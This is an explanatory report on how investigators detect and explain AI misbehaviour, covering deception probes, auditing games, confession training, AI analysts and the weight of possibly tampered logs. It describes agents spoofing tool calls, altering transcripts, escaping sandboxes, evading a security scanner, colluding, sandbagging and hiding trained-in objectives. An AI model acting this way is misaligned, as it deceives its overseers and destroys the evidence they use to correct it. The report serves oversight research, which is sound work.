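For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, which the next layer uses. These numbers are called activations, and they encode what the model has computed so far, such as the grammar of a sentence or the presence of a bug in a program.

A linear probe is a formula that turns one of these lists into a single score. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. Researchers record an average of (2, 1) when it makes honest statements and (3, 3) when it lies. The difference between the averages is (1, 2), and the probe uses those two numbers as its multipliers:

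score = 1 × first number + 2 × second number

The average honest statement scores 4 and the average lie scores 9, so the researchers might flag everything above 6.5. A new statement with the activation (2, 3) scores 8, so the probe flags it as a lie.

The probe has learned whatever separated the two sets of examples, which may not be lying. If most of the lies were denials, the probe could be detecting denials instead. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negative.

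A probe also finds only what researchers trained it to find. When they don't know what to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called sparse features, from a large dictionary. If the dictionary contains (1, 1) and (0, 1), the activation (2, 3) becomes twice the first pattern plus once the second. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, for example "legal language", so the name is an interpretation.

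### Do lie detectors work on new kinds of lie?

In an early study, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on activations from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code did not set the threshold for a flag in the way the 2025 paper described. The probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses when they set the threshold as described.

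Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then tried the same kind of probe on two groups of lying models. Some had prompts telling them to lie about trivia they knew. Thirteen others had been trained to hide something and deny it. One of these treated its user as a woman and used feminine word endings in French, but claimed to have no information about the user's gender. To confirm that these models were lying, the researchers kept only cases where the chain of thought showed that the model believed the opposite of what it said.

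The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.85 on the prompted liars and 0.52 on the trained ones. A new type of probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the chain of thought revealed.

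The older probe still picked up some of the signal. When Cooney and colleagues measured only how well it ranked lies above honest answers, it scored 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. The threshold, which they had set using ordinary text, was apparently wrong for these models. Investigators of a real incident would also have difficulty setting a threshold, because they would rarely have a collection of known lies by the same model.

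*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied an even harder case, in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A lie and an honest reply can then be identical, such as "I do not know the answer." On one model, a standard probe scored 0.12 on the ranking scale because it consistently ranked honest answers above lies. A crude check for whether the reply denied knowledge scored 0.916 without using any activations, because nearly all the lies were denials. A probe could therefore do well on this test by recognising the phrasing of a denial.

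To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues gave each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same denial after each. They used the difference in activations between the two sets to measure whether the model knew the answer. This measure separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. They also compared six detectors at a setting that flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, and no detector caught as many as half the lies on any model.

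### Why most flags can be false

If deception is rare, most of the transcripts that even an accurate probe flags will be honest. For example, if 1 per cent of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, a probe that detects 95 per cent of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones will flag 95 deceptive transcripts and 198 honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 |
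| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 |

The probe flags 293 transcripts, and 95 of them are deceptive:

share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive = 95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32 per cent

The flag is still useful, since it raises the probability of deception from 1 to 32 per cent. But anyone who treated it as proof of deception would be wrong about two times in three.

The same flag is more likely to be correct when there are other reasons for suspicion. If 7 per cent of the transcripts were deceptive, which is roughly the share that contained spoofed tool calls in July, about 78 per cent of the flagged ones would be. A probe is therefore more informative on the transcripts of agents already linked to an attack than in routine monitoring of everything a company runs.

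The 95 per cent in this example is also optimistic, since the best result in Al Zami and colleagues' comparison was 47 per cent detection with 1 per cent false alarms. With 100 deceptive transcripts in 10,000, a probe like that would flag 47 of them and 99 honest ones. About 32 per cent of its flags would again be correct, but it would miss more than half of the deceptive transcripts.

### Searching for planted faults

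Researchers test whole investigations with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Three of four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. This is good evidence for giving investigators more access, but it can't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

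Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that later played the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to finding the objective. However, Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

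Investigators did much worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could recognise sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. The team received the weights and test transcripts of five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, scored below their real ability unless the input contained a hidden cue. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits meant to look suspicious.

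After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only Oak correctly. They put the chance that each harmless model was sandbagging at over 90 per cent, and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Reading transcripts and trying different prompts had misled them. They even suspected Yew, a copy of a small model padded with layers that did nothing, because it performed worse than they expected for its apparent size.

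The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the investigators did not trust the scores enough to rely on them. One reason was that the probes also responded to a harmless model's overuse of double negatives. The probes gave no useful signal on Oak. Sparse autoencoders found some suspicious features, but researchers tried them only after they knew which models were guilty, so Taylor and colleagues could not say whether the features would have helped a team that didn't know.

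In a second phase, the investigators had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's did, so they identified it as sandbagging. They also dropped their suspicion of one harmless model, but they lost confidence that Oak was sandbagging, which left them with two correct answers out of five. They had run out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises where Oak underperformed. Later analysis showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

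This was the most effective method in the game, but it raised one harmless model's score on science questions by 10 points, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability. The method also changes the weights, so investigators who want to use it after an incident need to work on a copy.

### AuditBench

Most auditing games involve a handful of models, which is too few to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could submit ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

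The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and did not read that model's internals.

Tools that read or altered a model's internals helped mainly with the easier models. The agent's average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, its success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than without them.

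In one of the failures, the agent had a good clue from the sparse autoencoder but never worked out what was wrong with the model. The model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking how the model handled tests. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues. The agent in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer agents may already do so.

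A model that doesn't hide its behaviour is much easier to catch, even without examining its internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor received automated test results for three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. He correctly identified all five within two hours, mainly by reading the transcripts that scored as most suspicious. Examining internals is most useful when a model has written nothing incriminating.

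### Reading words the model has not written

A technique that Anthropic published in July 2026 tries to recover such unwritten content. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It turns an activation from the middle of the model into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is:

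word scores = W × J × activation

J is a table of numbers that describes how a small change in one layer's activations affects the last layer's activations, on average across 1,000 sample texts. W is the model's final step, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for each token. Averaging picks out ideas that the model could put into words in many situations, not just the word it is about to write.

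In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, while the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the reply.

The lens also gave relevant results on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. These words are striking to someone who already knows what the researchers trained the models to do. They would give other investigators a lead, but "reward" alone could have many explanations.

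Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form covers only ideas that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. A word missing from the output is therefore weak evidence that the idea was absent from the model's processing.

Finding a word doesn't establish a cause either. Suppose investigators suspect that the agent deleted the customer table because of a note in a project file rather than because the disk was nearly full. If the lens showed "note" and "obey" just before the deletion, that would suggest the agent was processing the note at that point. To find out whether the note mattered, investigators would have to experiment on the model's behaviour rather than inspect a fixed object. They would weaken that pattern in the activations, let the model continue, and see whether it still deleted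 the table. Researchers have used the same approach to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### Natural faults and models trained against probes

Nobody knows how well these methods would work on a fault that arose naturally, since almost all the tests used planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals. A natural fault might be spread much more widely.

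Planted faults could also be harder to find, in some respects, than faults that develop on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that developed the same strategy by itself might reveal it in its chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues add that many models built to lie may not be lying. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A probe that finds no lie in such a model may therefore be correct.

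Unlike the players of these games, investigators of a real incident have the advantage of already knowing what the model did, so they only have to explain it. But they have no known answer to check their explanation against. In AuditBench, a grader compared the agent's guesses with the behaviour that the researchers had planted. If a probe or a feature suggested a motive for HPIM, investigators would have to test it against logs, training records and re-runs.

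Developers could also spoil this evidence by using it in training. If they penalise a model whenever a probe flags it, the model may learn to behave the same way with activations the probe doesn't flag, much as models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to stop writing it down. Taylor and colleagues did not allow this in their game, and they mention earlier work showing that such training can defeat detectors that read internals. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the probes either, so the probe's fall to 0.52 happened without any attempt to defeat it. Before relying on a clean result, investigators should find out which probes the developer used in training and test the model with others.

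## Can an AI explain its own failure or analyse the evidence?

An AI system can be a witness in an investigation, when people ask it what it did, or an analyst, when they give it evidence to read. The two roles can overlap. In the July inquiry, GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts even though copies of it had taken part in the attack.

### Which copy is the witness?

Suppose investigators want to ask an agent why it deleted the customer table. If the original session is still open, the model can draw on everything it read and wrote during the run. In a new session, the model has the same weights but nothing from the run, so it can only guess why a model like itself might have deleted the table. It may present this guess as a memory without intending to mislead.

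Investigators can also give the transcript to a new copy of the AI. Its explanation will probably fit the record better, but the copy is reading the same document as the investigators, so anything it repeats from the transcript does not corroborate it.

A new copy might still be worth questioning if models had special insight into their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with models from six developers. They measured how often each model did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and asked it to predict how that rate would vary across situations. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

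| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |

The record helped, but an outside model used it better than the model the record was about. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves. The three largest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge.

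Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection on any subject, although it sometimes did.

These tests concerned predictions, so they don't show how well a model can explain a run that is still in its context. But they apply when investigators ask a new copy whether it would delete a table. Even a completely honest model might not reveal harmful goals. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to have harmful goals that it isn't aware enough of to report.

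### Rewarding a separate confession

Training can give a model a reason to hide its faults. If a grader rewards answers that look correct, a model that admits to taking a shortcut may lose the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method, developed by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, that rewards honesty separately.

After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

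The reward model usually can't detect whether the model cheated, so in principle the model could lie in its confession too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually earn more reward because a model can easily provide evidence of something it did wrong. Suppose the reward model accepts 50 per cent of false denials but 90 per cent of admissions that include the offending line of code. Training would then favour admissions, but it would favour lying if 95 per cent of false denials succeeded.

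The researchers tested the argument with a reward model that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the reward model got worse at detecting failures as training went on. The same reward model scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

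OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. An investigator who already knows that something went wrong needs the share of violations that the model hid or missed, which depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth of them.

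### Where confessions failed

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it means that confessions can't be relied on to reveal mistakes the model is unaware of. For example, an agent that tested the wrong copy of a program and believes its repair works would not report a failure.

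In a follow-up with somewhat improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model admitted bad behaviour more clearly after training than before on most tests. It seemed to confess less clearly after training on a test for sandbagging, in which it had been warned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent and gave wrong answers on purpose. When the researchers read the apparent failures to confess, most showed the model admitting that it had submitted wrong answers but not saying explicitly that it was trying to stay below the limit. Investigators could have found the wrong answers without the model's help, but they would have needed the confession to learn the motive.

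Confessions also follow a fixed format, so a model might answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem the questions don't cover. A chain of thought is more likely to reveal such a problem. Monitors often did worse when Barak and colleagues gave them the confession instead of the chain of thought, though many of those tests concerned the influence of hints rather than wrongdoing. On some tests, monitors did better with the confession.

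The method still worked when the model had written no chain of thought. This could make confessions more useful for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which often write little reasoning. A model that confesses in the original session can also draw on its internal processing from when it answered, including anything it did not write down. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps. They plan to compare confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's. OpenAI describes the study as a small-scale proof of concept.

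A model confesses only when someone asks it to. Researchers have also trained agents to use a reporting tool when they notice themselves scheming. According to *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. The July agents had no obvious tool like this. An analysis agent examined the few cases where an agent considered telling a human about the hacking, and found that some agents had decided it was not their task and others saw no easy way to do it. Some reported problems to the message board instead. A reporting tool would have given the agents an easy way to tell a human, but they would also have had to be willing to use it.

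### Questioning models about hidden knowledge

Researchers have tried to extract information that models have but do not disclose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep secrets and had another model try to guess them.

Planted secrets, like planted faults, may be easier to find than natural ones. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political subjects. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the treatment of Uyghurs or the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered truthfully, so they evidently had the information.

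The researchers asked the models 90 questions, ten times each. They counted a fact as revealed if a model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. Showing the models truthful answers to unrelated questions helped, as did further training on unrelated examples of honesty, but no technique removed all the false answers. When asked instead to judge whether their own earlier answers were false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model.

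This suggests that investigators should ask a model to assess its earlier statements as well as repeating the original question. The result may not apply to better-kept secrets, because the researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully.

It also concerns facts that every copy of the model has, rather than what happened in one run. A new copy of HPIM might reveal a habit or belief acquired in training, but not whether an agent deleted a message on 17 July.

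### Which claims can serve as leads?

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) offers a simple way to check a model's account by comparing its final report with what it observed. The paper tested six models on 100 tasks in which something had already gone wrong, and counted a concrete detail as fabricated if it required evidence the model had never received. Across 3,600 responses, a structured reporting format was associated with far fewer false claims of success, and most of the reports remained useful.

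Investigators can ask how an agent could have known each detail in its account. They can then look for records that would confirm or refute that detail.

| Statement by the agent | Possible check |
|---|---|
| "I made a backup before deleting the table" | Look for the backup and for the storage service's record of it |
| "I used a password from the configuration file" | Compare a saved copy of the file with the database's login record |
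| "A note in the project told me to delete the table" | Find the note in an earlier copy of the files, then restart the run without it |
| "I would have stopped if anyone had objected" | Restart the run with an objection added |
| "I did not mean any harm" | No direct check |

The first two statements are good leads because investigators can check whether the backup and the login record exist, whatever the agent intended. The next two need experiments, which can show only how likely the statements are to be true. Statements about intention are the weakest evidence, especially from a model that has already deceived someone, because it may keep deceiving people when questioned, as o1 did in Apollo's tests.

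A lead from a model is most valuable when it points to evidence that investigators did not know about, such as a second account or another place where agents left messages. Investigators should avoid suggesting such details in their questions, because the model may simply repeat them. Confirming one detail does not confirm the rest of the model's account. An agent could truthfully report a backup but lie about why it deleted a table.

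Unlike a human witness, an AI can be questioned repeatedly from the same starting point. Investigators can save the original session and reopen it for each question, so that earlier questions don't influence later answers. However, agreement among twenty copies is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people, because copies with the same weights may all make the same wrong guess.

### Why investigators needed AI analysts

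People could not have read all the July evidence in the six days the investigators had. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, they would total about 3 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 195,000 hours to read them, or nearly a century of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often managed large groups of other agents. The team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the team's limit for sending text to the model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

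The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check. The reports were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of these searches.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

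Some mistakes were omissions. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. An early search for deception missed the spoofed tool calls. In other cases, agents reported things that were not there. One made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. Another, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that turned out to be wrong when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between the July agents.

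The agents had particular trouble telling similar categories apart. One classifier could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so Wijk and colleagues combined the two in their charts.

Sol also tended to take the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A July agent had labelled a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository as routine diagnostics, and the analysis agent that wrote up the incident did not clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the write-up, and it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh. It pointed out that other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, as far as the July agent knew, the repository's owner might have too.

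A small experiment found a similar tendency in older models. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), language models had to explain another AI system's action in 20 cases where that action was demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases, and a Gemini model in 19. The models cited correct figures but used them to defend the action instead of questioning it.

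This bias could make the agents in the July findings look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol's choice of examples and its summaries may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. One of their more reassuring findings, that agents rarely tried to deceive people, came largely from Sol's searches. It may be right, but this bias would also produce that kind of finding.

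### Could the analyst have been lying?

The copies of Sol in the attack had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and more copies of the same model were now reading what those agents had said to one another. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading the transcripts might make collusion more salient to the copies doing the analysis. They noticed no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have caught it and do not rule it out.

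The errors they found look more like poor judgement than a cover-up. An analyst trying to protect the July agents would have had little reason to report 96 transcripts with false entries. But that argument is weaker for omissions, since nobody knows what the analysts left out.

Wijk and colleagues reply that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. They also say that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Both points seem right. Wijk and colleagues are less confident that they understand this incident than they are about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

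### Hugging Face's analyst from another developer

Hugging Face, which was responding to the same attack, had to analyse it before anyone there knew who was behind it. Its staff first tried commercial models available only through the developers' own services. The analysis required sending large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out.

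The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using GLM-5.2 worked through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed their order, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days. It does not give an error rate or explain how people checked the results, so its account can't be used to judge whether GLM-5.2 analysed evidence better than Sol. GLM-5.2 also had an easier task, because a log of actions is much shorter than transcripts full of reasoning and requires less interpretation.

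METR and Redwood's investigators ran into the same filters when they began using Sol. OpenAI switched the filters off for them and also supplied a less restricted version of the model for some of the work. This solved the problem, but the outside investigators then depended on the company under investigation for their main tool as well as for the evidence. Hugging Face advises other organisations to test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Investigators could do the same. An open-weight model could probably run on the developer's premises, so the need to keep transcripts confidential would not rule it out.

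### Does a different model family help?

Using another developer's model removes the most obvious conflict of interest. If an AI analyst might protect copies of itself, investigators should choose one with different weights and, if possible, different training. Hugging Face did this by accident. Nobody has published a comparison of how two model families analyse the same July evidence.

Some indirect evidence suggests that investigators would lose little by using a different model instead of the agent under investigation. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted their own behaviour from their own record no better than they predicted another model's behaviour from that model's record. But a model from a different family may still take the agent's side, because models from three developers did so when they justified wrong actions.

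### Planted cases and blind duplicates

Investigators could measure how much an analyst misses by planting known cases. Suppose they add 20 spoofed tool calls to the July transcripts, and the analyst finds 16 of them, or 80 per cent. If it also finds 96 transcripts with real spoofing, the true number is probably about 96 / 0.8 = 120. With only 20 planted cases, the true number could reasonably be from about 105 to 165. The estimate would also be too low if the planted cases were easier to spot than the real ones.

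Neither July inquiry reports planting known cases to test its searches, so for searches like these the method remains a proposal. The investigators did have a few natural test cases, such as the known spoofs that their search for tampering missed. They also tested their method of estimating times by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The estimates were within five minutes in 99.8 per cent of cases, but Wijk and colleagues point out that the hidden times were mostly from parts of the transcripts with many other known times nearby, where prediction is easy. Planted cases can also make a search look more reliable than it is if they are easier to find than real ones.

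Another possible check is to have two analysts search the same evidence without seeing each other's results. Their overlap gives an estimate of how many cases both have missed:

estimated total = (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) / cases found by both

Suppose the first analyst finds 96 cases, the second finds 80, and 64 are on both lists. The second analyst found two-thirds of the first one's cases, so it probably found about two-thirds of all cases. That puts the total at about 120. Together, the analysts found 112, so about 8 are still missing.

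The formula assumes that the analysts make independent mistakes. Two copies of Sol would probably overlook many of the same cases, so their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. Using analysts from two model families should work better, though they may also overlook some of the same cases.

The July investigation included repeated analysis, but apparently not blind duplicates. Repetition helped when OpenAI redid the outsiders' first attempt to trace board messages to transcripts and found twice as many authors. But asking another copy of the same model has limits, since the second opinion on the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository was even more lenient than the first.

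### Human reading and citations

People need to read a random sample of the evidence because the passages an AI analyst selects can reveal its false alarms but not what it missed. Wijk and colleagues read many messages from the board and passages from many transcripts. Analysis agents chose most of the transcript passages, but some were random. The investigators do not report an error rate from the random passages.

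Reading passages at random catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a person reads 300 random passages that the analyst ignored and finds nothing wrong, as many as 1 per cent of the ignored passages, or 10,000 in a million, could still contain something important. Investigators can find more with the same effort by reading more of the passages where tampering is most likely, such as those just after an agent breaks out of its container.

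Citations make the analyst's positive claims easier to check. In the July searches, Sol had to cite individual transcript entries and explain why each was relevant, so a person could check the explanation against the original. The investigators used this method throughout, and it helped them reject some claims. However, they found that short extracts were often hard to understand without much more of the surrounding transcript.

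A correct citation also doesn't guarantee a fair description. An analysis agent found the malicious change to the repository, but its summary left out the most important point. A person who checked only whether the cited entry existed would have approved the summary.

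## What can be learned from evidence that may have been altered?

Suppose someone has deleted a customer table, and investigators find no record of the deletion in an agent's log. The more often a guilty agent's log would also lack that record, the weaker this evidence is that the agent is innocent.

Imagine that an innocent agent leaves a clean log 95 per cent of the time, and that in the other 5 per cent something harmless looks suspicious. A guilty agent that leaves its log alone gets a clean one only 5 per cent of the time, when the logger happens to miss the deletion. But a guilty agent may also tamper with the log successfully, with probability t, and then the log is always clean. The likelihood ratio compares how often the two kinds of agent leave a clean log:

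likelihood ratio for innocence = 0.95 / (t + 0.05 × (1 − t))

The last column of the table shows how a clean log changes the opinion of an investigator who initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely.

| Chance that a guilty agent tampers successfully (t) | Likelihood ratio for innocence | Probability of innocence after a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 87% |
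| 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

If every guilty agent tampers successfully, a clean log is very slightly suspicious, because innocent agents' logs sometimes contain something odd.

The ratio can never exceed 1/t, because at least a fraction t of guilty agents will leave a clean log however good the logger is. With t at 0.1, a logger that never missed a deletion would raise the ratio only from 6.6 to 9.5. Keeping the old logger and reducing t to 0.01 would raise it to 16. In this example, investigators gain more from putting the log out of the agent's reach than from recording more detail.

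Nobody knows t for a real agent. Spoofed tool calls appeared in 7 per cent of the July transcripts, but that figure is not an estimate of t, because the spoofs hid nothing important and a reader could see the agents preparing them. Accidental losses weaken a clean record just as much as deliberate ones, and the July inquiry gives a rough figure for missing entries of all kinds. Of the 100 board messages that Wijk and colleagues traced, 7 had no matching action in the transcripts. So an agent's transcript is about 14 times as likely to lack a particular message when the agent didn't send it as when it did (1/0.07).

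### Planted entries and shared break-ins

Possible tampering weakens an incriminating entry as evidence less than it weakens a clean log. In the same example, a guilty agent that doesn't tamper leaves an incriminating entry 95 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an innocent agent. If a share t of guilty agents tamper successfully, the likelihood ratio for guilt is 19 × (1 − t), which is still 9.5 when t is one half. Tampering by guilty agents makes incriminating entries rarer without adding any to innocent agents' logs.

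Another agent might plant an incriminating entry in an innocent agent's log, however. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this has happened, the ratio for guilt falls from 19 to 6.6 even without other tampering. This was a real risk on the July message board, where one agent worried that a message "Could be another agent maliciously/spoofing". The risk was lower in the transcripts, since the spoofing methods that Wijk and colleagues describe changed the spoofing agent's own record. A damning message on the board was therefore only a lead until someone traced it to the transcript of the agent that sent it.

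A second record helps a great deal if an agent would need a separate break-in to corrupt it. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of tampering successfully with each of two records, and both are clean. The ratios multiply, giving about 43. If one break-in corrupts both records, the calculation is different:

likelihood ratio for innocence = 0.95² / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05²) ≈ 8.8

In that case, the second record raises the ratio only from 6.6 to 8.8, and a third record exposed to the same break-in would add nothing. In July, for example, agents gained both administrator rights over the message board's machines and credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors. If the board and the sensors' later records both showed nothing unusual, they would not be two independent pieces of evidence. Hugging Face's record of an event would be stronger evidence, unless agents had broken into the machine that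 recorded it.

### The argument for learning from early failures

These calculations matter beyond single inquiries because many people expect developers to make AI safe by learning from failures. They argue that early systems are too weak to do irreparable damage, so investigators can find the causes of early failures, and that the fixes will carry over to later, more powerful systems.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes a version of this argument. The company once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all mental work. It therefore treated early models more cautiously than their abilities warranted, and at first withheld GPT-2 in case people misused it. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI releases a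 system, watches what happens, and applies the lessons to the next, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example involving a model that OpenAI staff were trying out, built to work alone for very long periods. Someone told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public code site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so, whereas earlier models had given up.

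OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that reads a whole run instead of judging one action at a time. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, including a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff.

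This worked partly because the evidence was good. In another incident, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, but it explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so OpenAI did not have to work out the motive.

Tampering makes it less certain that investigators can find the causes of an incident. If an agent deletes the customer table and alters the log to blame a faulty backup script, the developer will repair the script. The developer can recover from the deletion, and the same repair may work on the next system, but it won't stop the next agent from deleting tables because the script didn't cause the deletion.

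### Why clumsy tampering should come first

A defender of the argument can answer that falsifying evidence takes skill, so weaker systems will do it badly before stronger ones do it well. The July agents' behavior supports this. One agent's transcript ends about 22 seconds after its first successful spoof, probably because the experiment had broken the environment it was running in. Another agent considered removing an entry from its transcript but reasoned that the edit would probably be detectable.

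The July methods also improved in steps over about 40 hours. The intermediate version could suppress a command's real output but not replace the command. It was the best version available for only about six and a half hours, but several agents tried it in that time and left examples in their transcripts.

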